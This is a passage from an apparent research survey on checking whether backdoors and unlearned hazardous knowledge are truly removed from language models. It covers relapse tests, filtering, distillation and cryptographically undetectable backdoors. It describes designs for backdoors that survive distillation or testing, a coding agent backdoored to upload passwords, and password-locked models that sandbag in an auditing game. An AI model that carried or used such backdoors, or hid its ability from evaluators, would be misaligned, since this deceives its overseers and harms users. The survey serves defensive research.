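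To find the window, the tester should first retrain the clean control with several random seeds, measuring it after every update instead of after every pass. The window closes when the clean model starts to misbehave. The tester also needs a positive control to show that a suppressed backdoor would return before the window closes. This can be a copy of the untreated model in which the tester has suppressed the backdoor by a method known to be incomplete, such as deleting one direction. The untreated model itself is unsuitable because its backdoor works before any retraining.

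If the clean model learns the behaviour before the positive control relapses, the retraining is too strong. Fewer examples or a lower learning rate should slow both models down and make the gap easier to see. The tester should choose these settings using only the controls, before retraining the treated model.

The loss on the poisoned examples is also useful because it changes gradually, whereas the attack success rate can jump from 0% to 100% between two measurements. If a treated model has the same success rate as the clean control but a clearly lower loss, it may still be closer to relearning the backdoor.

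### Why deleting one direction leaves a path back

In an adapter, A compresses the input to a few numbers (eight in this case), and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. Fu and Gao's treatment deleted a direction *u* from B and left A alone, so A still responded to the trigger. They show that when somebody continues to train this adapter on poisoned examples, the gradient on B along the deleted direction is

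*u*ᵀ∇*L* = *β* · average of (*u*ᵀ*g*)(*Az*)ᵀ.

Here *z* is the input to the adapter, *g* describes how the loss changes with the output, and *β* is a fixed scale factor. The first bracket is the error along *u*, which is large because the malicious output is missing. The second is A's response to the triggered input. If neither is zero and they don't cancel out on average, training starts to restore the deleted direction in B at the first step.

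Fu and Gao found a nonzero gradient along *u* in all 168 places, but almost any direction would have one. The stronger evidence is that *u* accounted for 3.5% of the gradient's energy on average, 31 times what they would expect for a random direction.

However, this formula doesn't explain the relapse after five examples, because Fu and Gao merged the adapter into the base model before that retraining, so A no longer existed as a separate matrix. To check this, they set B to zero, kept the poisoned A and merged the adapter. The resulting model relapsed no faster than the clean base model.

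The better explanation for the merged model is that the backdoor occupied several directions and they had deleted only one. About 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output was left. They tested this by deleting one more direction in each round, this time from both A and B:

| Rounds | Trigger's effect remaining | Attack success after 1 pass | After 2 passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
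| 1 | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 28% | 75% | 100% | 1.24 |
| 4 | 23% | 42% | 100% | 1.56 |
| 5 | 17% | 8% | 100% | 1.77 |
| 6 | 12% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |

The less of the trigger's effect remained, the more slowly the backdoor returned. Measurements after two passes would have hidden this entirely.

It is less clear that treating both sides matters. Five rounds on B alone left 18% of the effect. Attack success after one pass was then 17%, compared with 8% for five rounds on both sides, but this is a difference of only one prompt out of 12. In the larger test, with 50 prompts and three seeds, a single round on both sides did better, with attack success of 49% after one pass, compared with 100% for B alone.

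### What the two-sided method achieved

Fu and Gao's own method deletes six of the eight directions from both A and B at once. In the larger test, attack success was 0% after one pass and 100% after two, the same as for the clean base model, so by that measure the backdoor was gone. But the loss in the first pass was 1.98, slightly below the base model's 2.27, so measurements between the two passes might have shown the treated model learning the backdoor slightly sooner than the base model.

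But very little of the adapter was left. Its perplexity on ordinary answers was 24.1, compared with 24.6 when Fu and Gao deleted the adapter and 6.1 for an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples. Deleting the adapter also gives 0% after one pass and 100% after two. A defender who trusts the base model could get nearly the same result by deleting the adapter.

A second version replaces the six removed directions with ones from a clean adapter. Perplexity improved to 6.5, and attack success after two passes fell to 43% in the larger test. But the clean adapter alone had an attack success of 42%, so a defender who has one could use it instead. When Fu and Gao built the replacement directions from only 100 clean examples, attack success after two passes was 81%.

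The clean adapter seems to slow the backdoor down because its training pushes the model away from the malicious answers. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's output directions while keeping the size of every change the same, attack success after two passes was 100%, compared with 42% without the rotation. The adapter's resistance therefore depended on what it had learned, not on how much it had changed the weights.

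The results were worse for some other models and triggers. In the 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2.5, the backdoor returned completely after one pass, even with six directions deleted from both sides. The loss was 1.63, against 2.62 for the clean model, so the treated model still had a clear head start. In the 4-billion-parameter Spark-X2.6, deleting one direction from B didn't even suppress the backdoor, and the exact trigger still worked every time. The backdoor was spread over all eight directions, and Fu and Gao had to shrink the whole adapter to 30% of its strength to stop it. When the trigger was a double-negative sentence structure, the version with clean directions stayed at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two.

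### A more optimistic result for projection

A month earlier, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had introduced OrthoPurify, a method for removing backdoors from models that describe images or answer questions about them. The triggers are visual, such as a small patch of noise or a faint overlay, and they make the model respond "you have been hacked lol".

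OrthoPurify fine-tunes the public starting weights for a few steps on 64 clean examples to estimate the directions in which training without a backdoor would move them. It then deletes any main direction of the suspect model's update that is more than 50 degrees from the estimated directions. Attack success fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks.

Yang and colleagues then retrained treated copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples for two of the attacks. In copies treated with two older pruning methods, attack success returned to a high level with as few as 50 examples. It rose much more slowly in copies treated with OrthoPurify, and the team concludes that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

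The experiment can't establish that OrthoPurify removed the backdoor completely, because it doesn't include a model that was never poisoned. OrthoPurify left less of the backdoor behind than the pruning methods did. But a clean LLaVA given the same examples might have learned the backdoor even more slowly than the model treated with OrthoPurify, which would mean that some of the backdoor had survived.

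Fu and Gao wrongly list OrthoPurify among the defences that researchers have evaluated only by attack success before retraining, as the curves published by Yang and colleagues show. Fu and Gao retrained models treated with several other recent projection methods, but not with OrthoPurify, and found that the backdoor worked 92–100% of the time after one pass.

The two sets of results are compatible because OrthoPurify usually deletes several directions (between three and seven in one set of experiments), and Fu and Gao's rounds show that deleting more directions slows the relapse. OrthoPurify also deletes them from the input side of the matrix, so the argument about an untouched A doesn't directly apply. Researchers could settle the matter by giving a never-poisoned LLaVA the same 10 to 500 examples.

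Results also differ on whether projection is safe to use on a model that may be clean. Yang and colleagues report that clean models largely kept their performance. But when Fu and Gao treated a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's length. The results probably differ because OrthoPurify looks for directions that clean training wouldn't produce, while Fu and Gao's treatment deletes the adapter's strongest direction regardless of what that direction does.

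### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

Both teams retrained on the attacker's own trigger and response. Somebody who has downloaded a suspicious adapter usually knows neither.

Suppressing a backdoor without the trigger is easier than testing whether it is gone. Fu and Gao reduced attack success to 0.0% by using polite phrases such as "thank you" in place of the trigger, which worked because almost any suffix brings out the adapter's strongest direction. A defender without the trigger could do the same and see no misbehaviour, but would have no way to run the relapse test.

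One substitute is to guess the trigger, perhaps with candidates from a trigger scanner. Fu and Gao's measurements suggest that the guess has to be accurate, at least for larger models. On average, the 20 suffixes set off the backdoor 60.4% of the time in the untreated 0.5-billion-parameter model and 5.4% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter model. The exact trigger is one of the 20 and accounts for five of those 5.4 percentage points, so the other 19 almost never worked in the larger model. Retraining on a wrong guess would mostly teach the model a new backdoor, and the tester would learn little about the old one.

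If a model has several backdoors and the defender knows one trigger, they could run a held-out test by retraining the model on that backdoor and checking whether the other backdoors' responses return. But they would still need the other triggers to measure how often those backdoors work.

### Ordinary further training

The tester could also continue training the model on ordinary data and see whether the backdoor returns. Clean data can't teach the backdoor, so if it returns, the model must still have had it stored. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, training a model to stop talking like a pirate restored its backdoor.

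A negative result is harder to interpret, because ordinary training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a file of passwords to an attacker. The team then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might. They ran 3,000 updates on clean examples of successful work, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for fixing software bugs.

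The clean examples cut attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. If a backdoor works 7% of the time, a tester who tries 30 triggered prompts has about an 11% chance of never seeing it work.

In some cases, reinforcement learning may have strengthened the backdoor. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the task, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 prompts, that could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some of the datasets overlapped, attack success in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

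Another 3,100 updates on the same data brought the 7-billion-parameter model down only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new data then brought it down to 2%. However, the new examples also showed failed attempts instead of successful ones, so the larger drop may not have happened because the data was new.

Yang and colleagues saw backdoors survive clean fine-tuning too. After two passes through 1,000 clean examples, five of their six attacks on LLaVA's image captions still worked more than 83% of the time. In one test on another model, clean fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0.2%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 84% to 9%.

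All these backdoors were working when the clean training began, so the figures measure how well working backdoors survive it, not whether suppressed ones return. They do show that a developer can't rely on later training to finish an incomplete removal. An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor in advance to help it survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues did this with one backdoor, and it still worked 74% of the time afterwards, compared with 20% for the ordinary version.

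If ordinary training replaces the relapse test, the tester doesn't need the trigger to retrain the model but still needs it to measure the result.

### Planting a known backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a new backdoor and measure how easily the model learns it. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report that a model with existing backdoors starts with a lower loss on a new one than a clean model does. They planted nine backdoors in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then trained it and a clean copy on a tenth. The gap in loss was clear at the start but closed within a few steps, so this test also works only briefly. In another experiment, the gap was about the same whether the model had one backdoor or nine.

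The result is promising but may not hold for an unknown backdoor. Rachapudi and colleagues drew the existing backdoors and the new one from the same synthetic dataset, so the model may have learned the tenth more easily because it had already been trained on nine like it. The test also needs a clean version of the model for comparison. All their backdoors were active, and nobody knows whether a suppressed one would produce the same gap.

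Planted backdoors may be more useful for checking the treatment. Huang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor can overwrite one already there, so the defender should plant several in a separate copy of the suspect model. The defender then applies the same treatment they used on the original and runs the full relapse test on the planted backdoors. They know these triggers, so they can find the window properly. If the planted backdoors return quickly, the unknown one may well do so too. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the unknown one won't, since Fu and Gao's results varied so much between kinds of trigger.

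*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates what an unknown trigger does inside an image classifier. For each class, the method calculates the smallest change in the last hidden layer that would push every clean image into that class. An unusually small change points to the class the attacker chose. The method needs a short list of classes to check, which a model that writes free text doesn't have.

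### Compromised unlearning and who should run the test

The unlearning step can itself introduce a backdoor. Whoever carries it out can produce a model that seems to have forgotten the material when given ordinary prompts but recalls it when a hidden trigger is present. A relapse test on the forgotten facts might still expose the retained knowledge without the trigger, because that knowledge must be somewhere in the weights.

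Outsiders may be able to exploit unlearning too. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* that a request to delete certain training data can activate a dormant backdoor. Anyone who tested the model before the deletion would have seen it behave normally.

The party that removes a backdoor shouldn't be the only one to test the removal. A developer that has found a backdoor in its own model often has the trigger, some poisoned examples and the data to train a clean control, so it is the best source of test materials. But it also has a reason to want the model to pass, and it could get a misleading pass by stopping the retraining too early. An outside evaluator should receive those materials, along with the weights from before and after the removal attempt, and should choose the retraining examples and the stopping point.

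A customer who downloads an adapter with an unknown trigger can't run a proper relapse test. If the base model is trustworthy, the safest option is to discard the adapter and train a new one on clean data. In Fu and Gao's experiments, 1,000 clean examples and about nine minutes on a laptop's graphics card were enough to do this.

Developers who accept deletion requests need to repeat the backdoor tests after each round of unlearning, on the weights they are about to release.

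## Removal methods that hold up under retraining

A treated model does well in a relapse test if it relearns the forgotten material about as slowly as a model that was never taught it. Such results are rare. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, found no family of unlearning methods that works as well as retraining the model without the forget set. The methods that come closest either change the original training or build a partly new network.

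### Leaving the material out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first filtered text related to dangerous biology out of the training data. These filtered models are as close to never-taught models as filtering can get.

The filter had two stages. First, a simple program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. It kept the roughly 91% of training documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. Then a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest and rejected those that looked hazardous. The whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two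 or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main corpus.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version of the test in which the model scores each answer separately without seeing the others.

They then fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for two passes, or 305 million tokens and close to 10,000 updates. Two of the four runs changed all the weights and two trained low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard based on representation rerouting.

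Ten thousand updates is still a modest attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 updates can easily run a few thousand more, and that good training data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were also fairly weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the biology benchmark, and a stronger model might learn the missing material faster.

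Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. In an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a paper's abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly, so the two defences complement each other. But no defence or combination tested withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book questions. This counts against a claim that the model is safe to release, but not against a claim of removal, since a model can find an answer in the prompt without having stored it.

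O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. They tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text.

### Disagreement about how slowly ignorant models learn

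Later studies agree that filtered models relearn more slowly than unlearned ones, but differ on how much more slowly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with whole medical documents removed needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU. The model trained with individual medical words and phrases replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

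*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap for document filtering. The researchers trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens of fine-tuning to reach the ordinary model's loss on biology, and the filtered models needed 85 to 92 million.

The choice of text probably explains part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford's models had learned from educational web pages, so a little fine-tuning on medical papers could lower the loss just by teaching them the style of a journal article. Models trained on Wikipedia already know the style of its articles. An evaluator who measures recovery by loss should fine-tune on text in a style the model already knows, or also test the model with exam questions.

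Shilov and colleagues also tested a method of their own, selective gradient masking, which reserves a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the unwanted knowledge. Text labelled as biology can update only those reserved weights. On text that is clearly about something else, the model runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

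That is the pattern an evaluator hopes to see, and the method also handles wrong labels better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, filtering lost much of its effect once a few Spanish stories slipped through. With masking, the unlabelled Spanish stories still mostly updated the reserved weights. Masking needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

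Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and tried to make a model slower to learn than a filtered one. They removed the most medical 20% of their training text, then interrupted training after every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Their largest models, with about a billion parameters, needed these amounts of medical text to reach an unfiltered model's loss:

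| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

The last model took 20 times as much retraining as the filtered one to reach the unfiltered loss. Some of that difference may be real removal, because a filtered model still learns some medicine from the documents that remain. But the last model also took nine times as much retraining as the model with token filtering, which had much less medicine left to remove. Most of the delay is therefore probably resistance to learning rather than further removal, though Glarou and Jaggi leave this open. They also note that every model reached the unfiltered loss with little retraining. The most resistant one needed 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text used in its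 original training.

### Same outputs, different weights

All these methods have to be in place before training starts. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead worked on models that had already learned the unwanted material. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model on English only. Korean was the ability they wanted to remove from the first model.

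They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-taught model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the difference was close to zero. Judged by outputs, this is about as good as unlearning can get. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same probabilities. Training one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

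Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. The fresh network learned it about as slowly as the never-taught model. The team got the same pattern of results when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

The two students had the same teacher and gave nearly the same outputs, so the head start must have come from the weights that one of them inherited. The latent ability was in parts of those weights that had almost no effect on the outputs, so copying outputs couldn't remove it or pass it on. No comparison of outputs on that text could have distinguished the two students, either. The finding fits Siddiqui and colleagues' result that networks relapse most when unlearning has barely changed their weights.

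Developers don't normally have a model that was never taught the unwanted capability, so Lee and colleagues tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They suppressed Korean or multiplication with one of three standard methods, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, some nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher was poor. For example, RMU left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, and its student resisted relearning less well than the others.

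Distilling into a fresh network resembles the stem-cell transplants that have cured HIV, in that it replaces the place where the hidden material is stored. It is also nearly as expensive as training a new model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβ*N*.

Here θ_unlearned is the weights after unlearning, *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The weights are unchanged when α = 0 and completely random when α = β = 1. The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retained material.

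Raising α slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for the repair. β mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, with α at only 0.25. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance of robustness and general ability. The team attributes this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That is plausible, but confirming it would require running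 the full repair on a large model.

### Attempts without a new network

In 2026, several teams looked for ways to make ordinary unlearning last. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined which parts of a model's activations change. Across the forgotten text, activations vary a lot in a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly in the many others, the minor components. Unlearning mostly altered the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. With a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

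share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variance in a direction, *T* the number of retraining steps and *c* a constant. If *c*σ² is 0.1, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, they reverse 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average activation's direction and the dominant components from each activation before calculating the unlearning loss. This pushes the changes into directions that retraining is slow to reverse. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The underlying unlearning method was MLP Breaking, which moves outputs away from their original values in the layers thought to store facts.

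Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the evaluator retrains on some forgotten facts (T) and measures accuracy on others (V). The table gives accuracy on V before and after retraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Treatment | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
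| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The results in the last row are far better than any Deeb and Roger found for knowledge from initial training. If we use 25% as the score of a never-taught model and the untreated scores as the original model's, corrected recovery is 20%, 4% and 14%, compared with 91%, 64% and 91% for RMU. MMLU scores stayed within about 1.3 points of the original's 65.1%, so general damage doesn't explain the low recovery. Most of the gain comes from CIR, though. MCU alone changed little, but adding it to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by another 3 to 9 points.

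It is too early to say that the knowledge has been removed. Xiao and colleagues' formula implies that changes in minor components are slow to reverse, so a longer attack might reverse more of them, although they argue that the relevant gradients largely average out. They also describe minor components as storing information specific to individual examples, so their method may hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge hidden this way. Retraining on V itself, alongside invented facts of the same difficulty, would help to settle this.

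*RepSelect* (2026) supports the general approach of choosing carefully which representations to change. It tested three models with up to 15.7 billion parameters, and on WMDP's biology questions, only its method unlearned much without changing the model's other text too much. When the goal was to remove a willingness to assist with animal abuse, the best competing methods matched it at first, but retraining completely reversed their effects.

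Other new methods have done worse. *BLADE* (2026) nearly eliminated the forgotten answers on one TOFU test, but it still degraded when its developers retrained the model on the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 treated versions of Llama 3.1 with a short relearning attack. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but they had also stopped working on general text.

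### Cost and strength of evidence

| Approach | Cost | Evidence of removal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | A full training run plus under 1% | Serves as the never-taught model; resisted 305 million tokens | Missed documents, information in prompts |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | A full training run plus about 6% | Relearned as slowly as strict filtering | Small models only |
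| Noise and distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 60–80% of retraining | Matched filtering in 100-million-parameter models | Full repair of a large model |
| CIR with MCU (Xiao and colleagues) | A fine-tuning run | Low accuracy on V after training on T | No never-taught model, facts possibly hidden one by one |

A developer who knows the hazardous subject before training should filter it out of the training data. Reserved weights seem promising where labels are unreliable, but they still need to be tested on a much larger model. For a model that already exists, distillation has stronger evidence behind it, while CIR with MCU takes less compute. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which other researchers can use as matched controls. Few of them could afford to train models of that size themselves.

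### Whether distillation leaves backdoors behind

Distillation might remove a backdoor in the same way, since a student trained on ordinary prompts never sees the trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested this with six existing backdoors that make Llama 2 answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model into a clean one on a standard set of instructions. The attack success rate was between 10% and 93% in the teachers and below 6% in every student, at most 3 points above the rate without a trigger.

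The same team then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger is a set of common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of misbehaving, usually too little to change what it writes. A student trained to copy the teacher's probabilities learns this bias from training text that contains any of the words. Attack success in students reached about 60%, and the backdoor often transferred even when the attacker had guessed the wrong training set.

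Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested the two kinds of distillation separately, using a trigger of this type that causes refusals. Students trained only on the teacher's written answers refused 1.1% of triggered prompts on average, about the same as before training. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the same general instructions refused 57.5%, and one reached 85.5%, although their training data contained no examples of the backdoor.

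This matters for Lee and colleagues' method, which also matches probabilities, although their teachers had already unlearned the unwanted ability, whereas the teachers discussed above had working backdoors. A defender who knows the trigger could suppress the backdoor before distilling. If the defender doesn't know the trigger, it would be safer to train the student on the teacher's written answers instead of its probabilities, though Mansurov and colleagues found that written answers can also pass on some kinds of knowledge.

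The prompts used for distillation can also carry the backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the trigger "tq" in 150 of 3,000 prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, students from three model families gave the planted refusal at least 95% of the time. The team also trained students without a teacher, using the refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. The Llama and Gemma students still learned the backdoor, with success rates of 87–93%, so the poisoned examples were enough in those families. The smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reached only about 10% without the teacher.

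The position of the trigger also matters when testing a student. Gemma teachers responded to "tq" anywhere in a prompt, but students trained with it at the end of prompts responded only when it appeared at the end. A tester who inserted it only in the middle would have passed these students. Sumit and colleagues recommend trying several positions and also testing a student trained without the teacher.

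These are all attack success rates, so a student with a low rate could still have a suppressed backdoor. A second student distilled from a clean teacher would serve as the control in a relapse test.

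## How much evidence is enough

No number of passed tests can prove that a model lacks a behaviour. For any finite set of prompts, somebody could build a second model that gives the same answers to all of them but misbehaves on a prompt outside the set. Relapse tests are limited in the same way, because each uses particular data, learning rates and lengths of training, and an attacker may choose others.

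A passed test does make a hidden behaviour less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the test misses one. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a treated model has only suppressed a behaviour. The relapse test catches 80% of suppressed models and wrongly fails 5% of clean ones. After a pass, the chance of suppression is

0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%.

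Passing a second test with the same error rates would reduce this to 0.5%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same badly chosen learning rate, they will probably miss the same models, and passing the second will add almost no evidence.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In some cases, testing can't reduce the suspicion at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The paper proves that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses.

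The first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check to the finished model. If certain digits of an application form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only send applications would have to forge a signature to find one on which the two models differ. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help anyone sign a new one. The method works for any classifier, and the team showed that such a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent. But the guarantee doesn't cover testers who can read the weights, who might notice the added check.

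The second construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to a simple model in which the trainer draws a layer of random weights, leaves them fixed, and trains only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. A dishonest trainer uses the correct algorithm and the correct data but draws the random weights from a rigged distribution. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged model from an honest one, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

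This guarantee covers every efficient procedure that someone without the key could run on the weights. That includes fine-tuning a copy and measuring its behaviour, so a relapse test would fail too.

These proofs concern classifiers, and the second covers only models with a fixed random layer, whereas developers train every layer of a language model. The proofs also assume a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that ordinary training creates an undetectable backdoor by accident, or that a failed attempt at unlearning leaves one behind.

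### What poisoned data can plant

Most known backdoors in language models come from poisoned training examples, and for these the theory favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the malicious response. If the attack works, the model also recognises triggers that weren't in its training data. A defender with equally many labelled examples could therefore run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. This means the attacker can't use poisoning to teach a model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in the same way.

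Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. Neither side's models did better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

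The proof assumes the defender has examples of triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model normally lacks. Kaneko obtained some with an existing search method, which had to be given the malicious response in advance. The examples were good enough when a trigger consisted of up to eight required strings, but mostly not when it consisted of ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models.

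A developer that found poisoned examples in its own data needn't worry much about a cryptographically hidden backdoor. An untrusted uploader could have put one in a model, and a clean result on every test wouldn't rule it out.

### Removal without detection

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

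Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo *n* (keeping only the remainder after division by *n*) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each question is random by itself, even if *x* and *y* are not. All three answers are right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

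The method works only if the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks in which the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes/no functions that includes shallow decision trees. It is hard to see how the method could extend to a request to write a program or an email. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to replace the suspect part whatever it contains, for example by discarding an untrusted adapter.

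### False alarms and misses

Evaluators can also wrongly conclude that a model is hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners measured both kinds of error. A red team prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", meaning they hid some of their ability unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

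The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, but classified only one model correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models. It was confident enough to deploy only one model, Cedar, which was sandbagging by imitating a weaker model.

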